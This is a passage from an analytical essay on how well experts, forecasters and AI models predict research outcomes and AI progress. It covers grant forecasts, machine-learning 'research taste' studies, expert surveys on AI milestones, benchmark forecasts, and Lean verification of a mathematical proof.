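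Outsiders can also be too pessimistic. In McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion*, Kimmelman describes a 2020 survey in which vaccine experts generally thought a COVID-19 vaccine would be available to the public in summer 2021 at the earliest, and perhaps not until 2022. They gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would not report that the vaccine worked. The first large trials reported high efficacy in November 2020, and every American adult was eligible for a vaccine by April 2021. Governments had spent unusually large sums and companies had pursued many vaccines at once, so past vaccines were a poor guide.

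### A funder that scored itself

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy asks its staff to attach probabilities to predictions about their grants. By March 2022, it had recorded 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them, with a Brier score of 0.217. Accuracy was not clearly related to how far ahead staff were predicting, but only 13% of the predictions were about events four or more years away.

A Brier score can be split into three parts, which show where a forecaster's errors come from:

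Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is a penalty and discrimination a credit. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and it peaks at 0.25 when half of them do. The table compares Open Philanthropy's staff with the trial investigators, whose discrimination can be worked out approximately from the other figures:

| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
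|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grants | 0.004 | 0.037 | 0.250 | 0.217 |
| Investigators: significant benefit | 0.064 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Investigators: full recruitment | 0.150 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Investigators: finished on time | 0.406 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.52 |

The investigators who predicted whether a trial would show a benefit seem to have been better at discrimination than Open Philanthropy's staff, but they scored worse because they were too optimistic. Just lowering their probabilities would have improved their score a great deal. The same correction would have done almost nothing for Open Philanthropy's staff, although they were overconfident when they gave probabilities of 90% or more. A forecaster would get a discrimination credit of 0.037 by sorting events into two equal groups, with 69% of the events happening in one and 31% in the other. That is useful to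 a funder with hundreds of grants, but it leaves a lot of doubt about any single grant.

Open Philanthropy's staff also had a stake in the grants they were predicting, so having a stake doesn't always ruin calibration. They knew someone would check their forecasts, which may have helped. But staff usually checked their own forecasts, and they also chose the questions. Nobody else answered the same questions, so the score can't show whether an outsider would have done better.

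## Can machine-learning researchers predict which ideas will work?

Machine learning ought to be a good field for forecasting research. Many experiments finish within days and produce scores on shared tests, and researchers can learn from thousands of published results. People in the field credit good researchers with "research taste", a skill at choosing problems and experiments. Since 2025, several teams have tested parts of that skill against outcomes.

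### Picking the better of two published ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, compared specialists' forecasts with an AI system's. Each question described two methods with the same aim, such as two ways to make a chatbot break its rules, and listed the benchmarks (standard tests) on which a conference paper had compared them. The forecaster had to name the method that did better on more of these benchmarks. Both methods' results came from the same paper because results from different papers can differ for other reasons, such as how each team prepared its data.

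The 25 specialists worked on language processing, five on each of five topics, including alignment. About two thirds had published on their topic. The majority view of the five specialists on each topic was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%). Taking only the best specialist on each topic raised this to 60.0%. Wen and colleagues also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. This system got 64.4% on the specialists' pairs and 77% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs.

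Percentages from 45 pairs are very uncertain. If a forecaster is right about a share p of all such pairs, the standard error of their score on n pairs is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 45, the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points. A 95% range extends roughly twice that far in each direction, so the majority's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The specialists may have had some skill, but probably not enough to be right 70% of the time. The AI system beat them by seven pairs. Two equally good forecasters who answered independently would differ by at least that much about one time in six, so this is only weak evidence that the system was better. Its 77% accuracy on the full set has a margin of error of about 2 points, so it clearly had some skill.

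The 60.0% is not evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues chose the best specialists by their scores on the same pairs. If five people guessed the answers to nine pairs by tossing coins, the best of them would score about 69% on average. The specialists agreed with their own majority 75% of the time, but this is weak evidence of a shared sense of what works, because five coin-tossers would agree with their majority 69% of the time.

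Training on past results made the AI system much more accurate. Without that training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. Wen and colleagues call this no better than guessing, but they counted an answer as right only if the model picked the correct idea in both orders in which the pair was shown, so guessing at random each time would have scored 25%. On 33 comparisons between an unpublished idea and an existing method, the trained system scored 63.6%, give or take about 16 points.

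The design leaves out much of what researchers do when they choose a project. All the pairs came from published papers, so they include few ideas that failed too badly to be written up. As with the NIH grants, experts may be better at spotting hopeless proposals than at ranking reasonable ones. The scoring also ignored margins, so a method that narrowly won two tests out of three counted as the better one. The specialists spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, whereas someone about to spend months on an idea would read more, ask colleagues and try a small version first.

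### Questions with a clear winner

Researchers beat chance when one option is reliably better. In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave ten machine-learning researchers 50 questions. Each presented a small artificial data set and three recipes for training a neural network on it. One recipe had come out best in all ten runs from different random starting points. The researchers picked the winner 51.0% of the time on average, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The best researcher got 66.0%, and leading language models got about 76% on a set of 500 questions.

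For four language models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy with k options was close to

a + (1 − a)/k

as if the model knew the answer to a share a of the questions and guessed the rest. Applied to the human scores, this formula implies that the average researcher knew about 27% of the answers and the best researcher about 49%, compared with 64% for the leading models.

A few rules of thumb were enough to beat the average researcher. A short decision tree based mainly on the optimizer (the procedure for adjusting the network) and its step size scored 61.8%, though it had the advantage of training on similar questions. People may be stronger on network design. When only the design differed, the best researcher scored 65%, against 58–61% for most of the leading models and 38% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But 65% is probably 11 questions out of 17, so it could easily be luck. All the networks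 were tiny, and Ren and colleagues caution that their questions are narrower than real choices between experiments.

Experts may also know which of their predictions to trust. *SciPredict* (2026) tested forecasts of experiments in the natural sciences. Specialists were right only about 20% of the time overall, but 80% of the time on the questions they rated most feasible to predict and 5% on those they rated infeasible. If machine-learning researchers can also tell which of their predictions are reliable, a small set of their judgements could be trustworthy even with an overall accuracy near 50%. Wen and colleagues asked only for a choice between two ideas, not for a confidence rating, so their data can't show whether researchers have this ability.

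### Judging ideas before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, followed ideas from proposal to result. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea for a new way of prompting language models. Specialists had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. Reviewers who did not know whether a person or an AI had produced each idea scored the proposals from 1 to 10, and a similar group later scored the finished projects:

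| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the ideas were carried out, and lower on all four afterward. With only 43 ideas, the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance. But the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, so the first reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones. More reviewers would not have removed this bias, because the reviewers shared it.

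The reviewers' average prediction of effectiveness was almost exactly right for human ideas. They were much worse at predicting which ideas would do well, since scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases. The correlation for excitement was moderately negative for the AI ideas. Some of this weakness must come from noise, because only a few people scored each idea.

The written reviews suggest why the proposals were hard to judge. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would then be. One admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Once they could see the results, reviewers noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that almost nobody had mentioned earlier. Reviewers had also given some AI proposals credit for plans that were too expensive to carry out. In six of these, the researchers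 replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding these six did not change the overall finding.

### Choosing one experiment after another

Researchers can usually run an experiment and use the result to choose the next one, so they rarely have to commit to an idea in advance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well people and AI models choose experiments this way on eight machine-learning problems, covering topics such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

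The test splits the work between two roles to separate the choice of experiments from programming skill. The person or model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words and interprets the result. A second AI model, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. Every Researcher works with the same Coder, which is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one GPU, the kind of chip used to train AI models.

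Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at leading AI companies. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the subject. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much GPU time a model and the expert need to reach the same score. If the expert finishes 40 hours with a score of 70 and the model reaches 70 after 20 hours, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model instead finishes its 40 hours at 60, a score the expert reached after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. For models far from human level, Jaffe and Sherburn make the comparison in steps, through other models.

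The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). Its advantage was mostly speed. Its final improvement over a deliberately weak starting solution was only 1.14 times the expert's. The comparison was demanding because it set the model's average over several attempts against the best human attempt on each problem. But every problem came with a clear score and quick feedback, and nobody had to decide which problem was worth solving.

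In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts at four of the problems. Each model saw a description of the experiment, along with earlier experiments from the same attempt and their scores. The researchers divided each prediction error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Predicting no change from the previous score gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation between runs makes an average error below about 0.21 impossible. The newest models closed about half of the gap between those two errors.

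The human experts did not take this test. Some of the 1,173 experiments came from them, but Jaffe and Sherburn report predictions only from models, so it is unknown whether the experts who chose experiments well could also have predicted the results.

The experts' methods suggest that they relied heavily on learning from results. They proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, roughly twice as many as Opus 5.5, and usually changed one thing at a time. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn read closely, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated a run to check for luck. An expert with these habits can do well with only average foresight, because they lose little time on ideas that don't work and seldom mistake noise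 for improvement.

### Ranking one's own experiments

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether AI agents can tell which of their own proposed experiments are most worth running. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model working alone proposed five small experiments, and so did a team of copies of the same model. The agents estimated the probability that each experiment would pass a threshold they had set, then ranked the five. Other AI agents tried to run all 415 experiments, including the low-ranked ones that researchers would usually abandon.

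Three AI auditors then judged the results. The agents' top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite in 38% of lists, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment that the agent had written down first matched the auditors' favourite about as often. Kanke estimates that the agents' ranking beat this rule by 3 percentage points, with a 95% range from 8 points worse to 15 points better. The top-ranked experiments were also no more likely than random picks to be sound, valuable and new.

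The agents were somewhat better at forecasting whether an experiment would pass its threshold. Their Brier score was 0.192, against 0.240 for a rule based on how often experiments passed for the other papers. However, a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five plans did about as well, so the agents' own searching and reading of code gave them no measurable advantage. Similarly, trial leaders may predict their own results little better than informed outsiders can.

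The agents also tended to rank safe experiments highly. Their first choices passed the threshold 47% of the time, compared with 29% for their last choices. Favouring safe experiments is a poor way to learn, because researchers don't change their plans after a result they all expected. AI models made all the judgements in the study, so it can't show how human researchers would compare.

### Predicting and steering

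These studies cover two skills, judging an idea before seeing any results from it and deciding whether to continue after doing part of the work. Research taste may consist mostly of the second skill, which would explain how researchers can make steady progress in a field where specialists do hardly better than chance at picking the better of two ideas.

Testing ideas briefly before committing to one can make up for poor foresight. Suppose two researchers each have twelve weeks and the same eight ideas, only one of which works. A full project takes eight weeks, so each has time for one. Anna chooses without testing any ideas. Her predictions are twice as good as chance, so she picks the right one 25% of the time. Ben can't predict better than chance, but he spends half a week on a pilot of each idea and then picks at random among those that looked promising. If each pilot has an 80% chance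 of being right, Ben succeeds about 42% of the time. His advantage disappears if pilots are right only about two thirds of the time, and if they are no better than a coin toss, his chance of success falls to one in eight.

Jaffe and Sherburn found some evidence that feedback matters this much. They hid the scores, and the data used to calculate them, in versions of four problems. The multipliers of the two models they tested fell to 49% and 40% of their normal values, although with only four problems the drops could be due to chance. Both models built their own tests instead, and the weaker model's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

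Results from earlier projects can also improve predictions about new ones. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model records of experiments from three projects that train language models, then asked it to choose among changes to a fourth. The records cut its regret (how far its choices fell short of the best available) by 78%. The gain that Wen and colleagues got from training on 6,000 past pairs is consistent with this. Some apparent foresight may come from feedback from other people's experiments.

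Predicting an idea's effect without testing it is still useful when there are many ideas. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) reports how well five language models predicted the effects of 269 changes to machine-learning programs. The best, Opus 5.5, got the direction of the effect right 82% of the time and had an R² of 0.49, meaning that its predictions and the outcomes shared about half their variation. The study included no human forecasters, and its task was easier than choosing among serious proposals because the models that wrote the ideas had been asked to make half of them harmful.

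Under a simple model in which predictions and outcomes follow bell curves, the idea a forecaster ranks first achieves, on average, a fraction √R² of the best idea's gain. For Opus 5.5, that fraction is 70%. A forecaster who explained only 1% of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.01), as the NIH's scores did for citations, would still get 10% of the best idea's gain. A gain of that size is worth having if ranking takes little effort, but it is far too small to justify committing years of work to the top idea without testing it.

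Bansal and colleagues also report that all five models underestimated large changes. Some underestimation is expected, because a forecaster with incomplete information should make cautious predictions. Opus 5.5's predictions rose by 0.61 for each unit of actual change. If Opus 5.5 had adjusted perfectly for its own uncertainty, the figure would have equalled its R² of 0.49, so its predictions were slightly too extreme.

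The evidence that researchers steer well comes from problems where they get a score within hours. A research agenda can run for years before anyone knows whether it helps with the problem it was meant to solve, and its early results may measure the wrong thing. Researchers on such an agenda are in the same position as Ben when his pilots are unreliable. Their success at steering short experiments is weak evidence that they can choose the right agenda, and they may gain more from finding better early tests than from refining their predictions.

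Kanke proposes giving agents and human researchers equal budgets to divide among their own experiments, and letting both groups change their allocations after seeing the first results. Comparing each group's first and last allocations would show how much of its success came from foresight and how much from adjusting to results.

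## How accurate have forecasts of AI milestones been?

Machine-learning researchers also make forecasts about their field as a whole, such as when computers will translate as well as people or prove new theorems. They have done so for almost seventy years, long enough to compare many of the forecasts with what happened.

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Simon and Newell were right that computers could do these things, but their deadline was almost thirty years too early. They also expected chess programs to rely on human-like rules of thumb, but Deep Blue won largely by examining about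 200 million positions a second.

Other early researchers were more cautious. In the early 1970s the British computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 colleagues when machines would reach human-level intelligence. Most chose 20 years, 50 years or more than 50, in roughly equal numbers. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the experts had predicted it would arrive in 15 to 25 years, and the experts' predictions overall looked much like those of non-experts.

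Predictions of human-level AI take decades to check, and people disagree about what would count. Predictions about narrower tasks are easier to score.

### The 2016 survey

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 they contacted, 352 replied. Respondents estimated when milestones such as folding laundry and writing a best-selling novel would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve them within a year if it chose to. The survey covered 32 milestones, but each respondent saw only four, so each milestone received between 24 and 52 answers.

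Levermore (2023) checked the list in February 2023 and judged that AI had met ten of the milestones. The experts' probabilities implied about nine, and their Brier score was 0.21. In his *Asterisk* essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the results with the dates by which experts gave each milestone an even chance of being met. Six milestones had arrived early and six were late. Only one, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, had missed the date by which experts were 90% sure it would be met. He concluded that the experts had got the pace of progress "just right".

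The match between nine and ten depends heavily on when Levermore counted. According to Alexander, ChatGPT met five of the milestones when it was released in November 2022. A count made a month before that release would have found about five, and the experts would have looked much too optimistic. Because a single system can meet several milestones at once, the total is closer to one piece of evidence than to 32 independent ones.

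The Brier score is also less impressive than it looks. Someone who gave every milestone a 29% chance, the experts' average, would have scored 0.216. Levermore rounded the experts' probabilities down to the nearest figure they had given, which he thought was unfair to them. Estimating the probabilities between those figures instead also gives the experts a score of 0.216. They were about right on how many milestones AI would meet, but their score is no evidence that they knew which ones.

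### The order of the milestones

To test whether experts knew which areas would advance fastest, Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones. The score worsened to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that they did. However, he shuffled only once. The average score over all possible shuffles is 0.27, and about one in nine shuffles would score at least as well as the real forecasts.

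Among Levermore's ten milestones, there was a 61% chance that a randomly chosen milestone AI had met had an earlier forecast date than one it had not (an AUC of 0.61). With so few milestones, the true AUC could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8.

The experts' ranking looks worse now, because AI has since met the two milestones they expected last. This table shows some of the 32, with the median date for an even chance and the median probability that other respondents gave for 2026:

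| Milestone | Even chance by | Chance by 2026 | First met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 70% | 2019 |
| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2020 | 90% | Not by mid-2023 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 50% | 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2021 | 55% | Not by mid-2023 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 25% | 2023 |
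| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 | 50% | 2021 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 5% | 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 5% | 2026 |

The Putnam date is based on the result of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam. The best student scored 90. The last entry is debatable because the milestone also required AI to come up with the theorems, but people posed most of the problems that AI solved in 2026.

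Including the history essay and these two, AI has met at least 13 of the milestones. If the other 19 remain unmet, the experts' ordering has an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. Leaving out the theorem milestone raises it to 0.56. AI can probably now also translate as well as a fluent amateur, read aloud like a voice actor and recognise an object after seeing one picture of it. Counting those three as met, along with the theorem milestone, gives an AUC of 0.52.

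Respondents to a repeat of the survey in 2022 were no better at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between their predicted order and the actual one. They again expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone first.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Survey respondents forecast each milestone in one of two ways. Some gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, while others gave its chance of being feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Consistent forecasters would give matching answers, since both questions are about how the probability of feasibility changes over time.

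Experts asked for years often gave different forecasts from those asked for probabilities. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the medians for both versions of the question. For six milestones, including laundry and telephone banking, the median answer from people asked for years was that there would be a 90% chance of success within ten years, while the medians from people asked for probabilities were 40–70% for the same period. Across all 32 milestones, the first version implies that AI would meet about 18 or 19 by mid-2026, and the second about 13. The choice of version therefore affects how optimistic the experts look when the survey is scored. Grace and colleagues averaged the two in their own estimates because earlier research did not show which was more accurate.

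The effect of asking for a date rather than a probability varied by milestone. For 15 milestones, people asked when there would be an even chance of success gave a median answer of ten years. People asked for the probability of success within ten years gave less than 50% for seven of these milestones, exactly 50% for five and more than 50% for three.

Wording mattered even more for human-level AI. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast was a 50% chance within 45 years. When they asked about full automation of every occupation instead, the figure was 122 years. It should not be higher, because machines that can do every task can also do every job. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Seniority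 and citations made no clear difference.

Alexander suggests that most respondents had never thought about these questions in detail and made up answers on the spot. The 2022 survey of 740 respondents supports this. It deliberately kept milestones that AI had already met. The AI Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected that milestone in 2027. AI had been able to write simple Python programs since 2021, but the median forecast was 2025.

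Respondents expected five of the milestones to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT met them about three months after the survey. Some respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something that had already happened, but that does not explain these forecasts, because the five milestones had not yet been met.

When Alexander was writing in 2023, nine milestones had arrived before the 2022 respondents' median dates. None could yet have been late, because all the median dates were in 2024 or later. Eight of the nine arrived when respondents had given them less than a 10% chance, which is more informative than the count of early and late arrivals. Even if respondents had given all 32 milestones a 10% chance of arriving by then, only about three should have arrived.

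The median forecast date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. It would not have moved if respondents had stuck to their dates, and it would have moved six years if they always answered "about ten years". Alexander compares this to Platt's Law, the observation that people always put human-level AI about 30 years away. He thinks people give a number of years partly to express how hard a task sounds. If so, the 2016 respondents could have been right because AI happened to take off around the time their usual answer pointed to.

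### Benchmarks and simple baselines

Forecasts of benchmark scores avoid some of these problems, because a benchmark is a fixed test with a known starting score. The first such forecasts were still inaccurate. In 2021, Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of math contest questions (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). Forecasters expected the best AI to solve 12.7% of the questions by mid-2022, but the model Minerva solved 50.3%.

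The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people in 2022 about risks to humanity, including AI. Some were experts in the subjects and others were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Of its 172 questions, 38 had been settled by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

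| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, especially the superforecasters. But the four results are not independent, because better language models raised the scores on all of them.

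The tournament's forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. One possible reason for the difference is that a company can improve and test a language model within months, whereas cheap hydrogen requires large plants that take years to finance and build.

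Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's and probably somewhat better than "no change", but it did not beat the trend rule.

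According to Alexander, combined forecasts on the website Metaculus were more accurate than a simple rule, Laplace's rule, both on 56 questions about AI and on the full set of 1,373 questions. The improvement was smaller on the AI questions (0.88 points against 1.25), but those questions may have been harder.

### Forecasts since 2025

A survey by the website AI Digest, which collected forecasts for the end of 2025, had the best results on benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, reports the median forecasts of its 421 participants. The last column divides the gain they expected by the gain that occurred:

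| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Result | Expected gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

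Many participants could start from a higher score than the table shows, because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. On SWE-Bench Verified, they expected almost 1.8 times the actual gain over o3's score of 71.7%. Their forecasts were least accurate on Cybench. Epoch AI found that some participants had not extended the existing trend, while others thought that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

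Participants were less accurate about effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure, at the top of the growth rates that many participants mentioned, would have given only $19 billion. Participants also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

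The participants were mostly readers of AI Digest's newsletter and followers of its social media account. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, and that half forecast no better than the rest. In the 2022 tournament, too, short-term accuracy barely correlated with people's views on long-term risk. Accurate forecasts of next year's benchmarks are therefore little reason to trust someone's date for human-level AI.

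AI Digest has repeated the survey for 2026 with help from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the new questions, which cover benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. These forecasts are also for the end of the year, so nobody can score them yet.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so the 2026 forecast amounted to about two problems and GPT-5.2 solved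 five. With so few problems, luck can easily change the number solved by one or two.

The panel's forecast for longer tasks was also too low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. In spring 2026 the best figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model from Anthropic reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

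### Too slow or too fast

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including some he had made as a member of a panel of forecasters. He had predicted a top score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists predicted, but the top score had reached 94% by September. He had also given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of 2027. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

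Todd blames his early errors partly on a change of pace. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, so they were too low when the new one continued. That approach was reasonable at the time, and the same forecasts would have looked sensible if progress had slowed again. He was right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

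Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described very rapid progress towards superhuman AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The scenario expected a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. However, OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario.

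By 2026 the group's forecasts looked too slow instead. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) said that their expected dates had barely changed. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. The forecasters calculated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Under their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by then had less than a 4% chance.

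Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded by moving their forecasts much earlier. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, even the most bullish of them had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

If METR's estimate is right, this revision shows that the earlier model was wrong about the speed-up. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The new dates may still be too early, since the group has already erred in both directions.

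### Why trends are easier to forecast than abilities

Some people are good at forecasting benchmark scores but not at forecasting which abilities will come next. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, finished third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey for 2025. In January 2026 she predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, giving five tasks about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%.

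Cotra reviewed her forecasts in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of them, while progress in organising events and making videos was roughly on track. One of the 20% tasks was to write a paper fit for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra judged that they had met this prediction in spirit, although they still explained their results badly. One of the 80% tasks was to organise a birthday party for about 20 children, and she could not tell whether any AI had managed it. With four months of the year left, only one pair of tasks had clearly come in the wrong order, again because of unexpected progress in mathematics.

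Benchmark scores are easier to forecast partly because forecasters have earlier scores to extend. Scores on many tests follow an S-curve that levels off near 100%. A simple formula for such a curve, where s is the score as a fraction and t is time, is

ln(s/(1 − s)) = a + bt

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of solving a problem, and it rises by b each year. If b is 1, a score of 2% becomes 5% after a year, then 13%, 29%, 53%, 75% and 89%. Someone who sees the score rise by 3 points in the first year and expects the same rise every year will predict 14% for the fourth year, when the score will be 53%.

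For FrontierMath, this method's forecast depends heavily on the starting point, and the formula has no rule for choosing one. The best score rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025. Extending that curve gives about 91% for September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But a forecaster who started from o3's 24%, announced only weeks after the 2% score, would have predicted about 55%.

Forecasters have no trend to extend for an ability that no AI yet has, such as planning a wedding. They may instead judge by how hard the task is for people, which would explain why the 2016 respondents expected AI to master Angry Birds in four years and the Putnam math contest in 35. Difficulty for people was a poor guide in this case. Computers can check many mathematical answers automatically, so companies can train models on huge numbers of problems, whereas nobody has a similar supply of wedding plans with reliable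 scores.

General progress can also come about in more ways than progress on any single ability. More computing power, more data and better training methods can all raise an average score, and a forecaster does not need to know which will contribute most. For example, the actual 2023 scores on MATH and MMLU were well within the ranges Steinhardt had forecast, although he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. The chip roadmaps' forecasts of line width also succeeded because there was more than one way to make progress.

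The experts may not be to blame for some of the errors in the order they predicted. In the 2016 survey, they forecast what a leading laboratory could do if it chose to, but Levermore and Alexander could count only what somebody had done and announced. Laboratories moved much of their effort from games to language models after 2016, so the Angry Birds milestone may have gone unmet partly because few people were working on it.

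## How well have mathematicians judged which open problems were within reach?

Fast progress in mathematics proved many forecasts about AI wrong and settled questions that mathematicians had made predictions about. Mathematics is an unusually clear test of such predictions because a well-posed problem has a definite answer and other people can check a proof step by step.

Computers now do much of the proof checking. Alpöge wrote his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a program verify every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within about a day. Two programs confirmed that it proves the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

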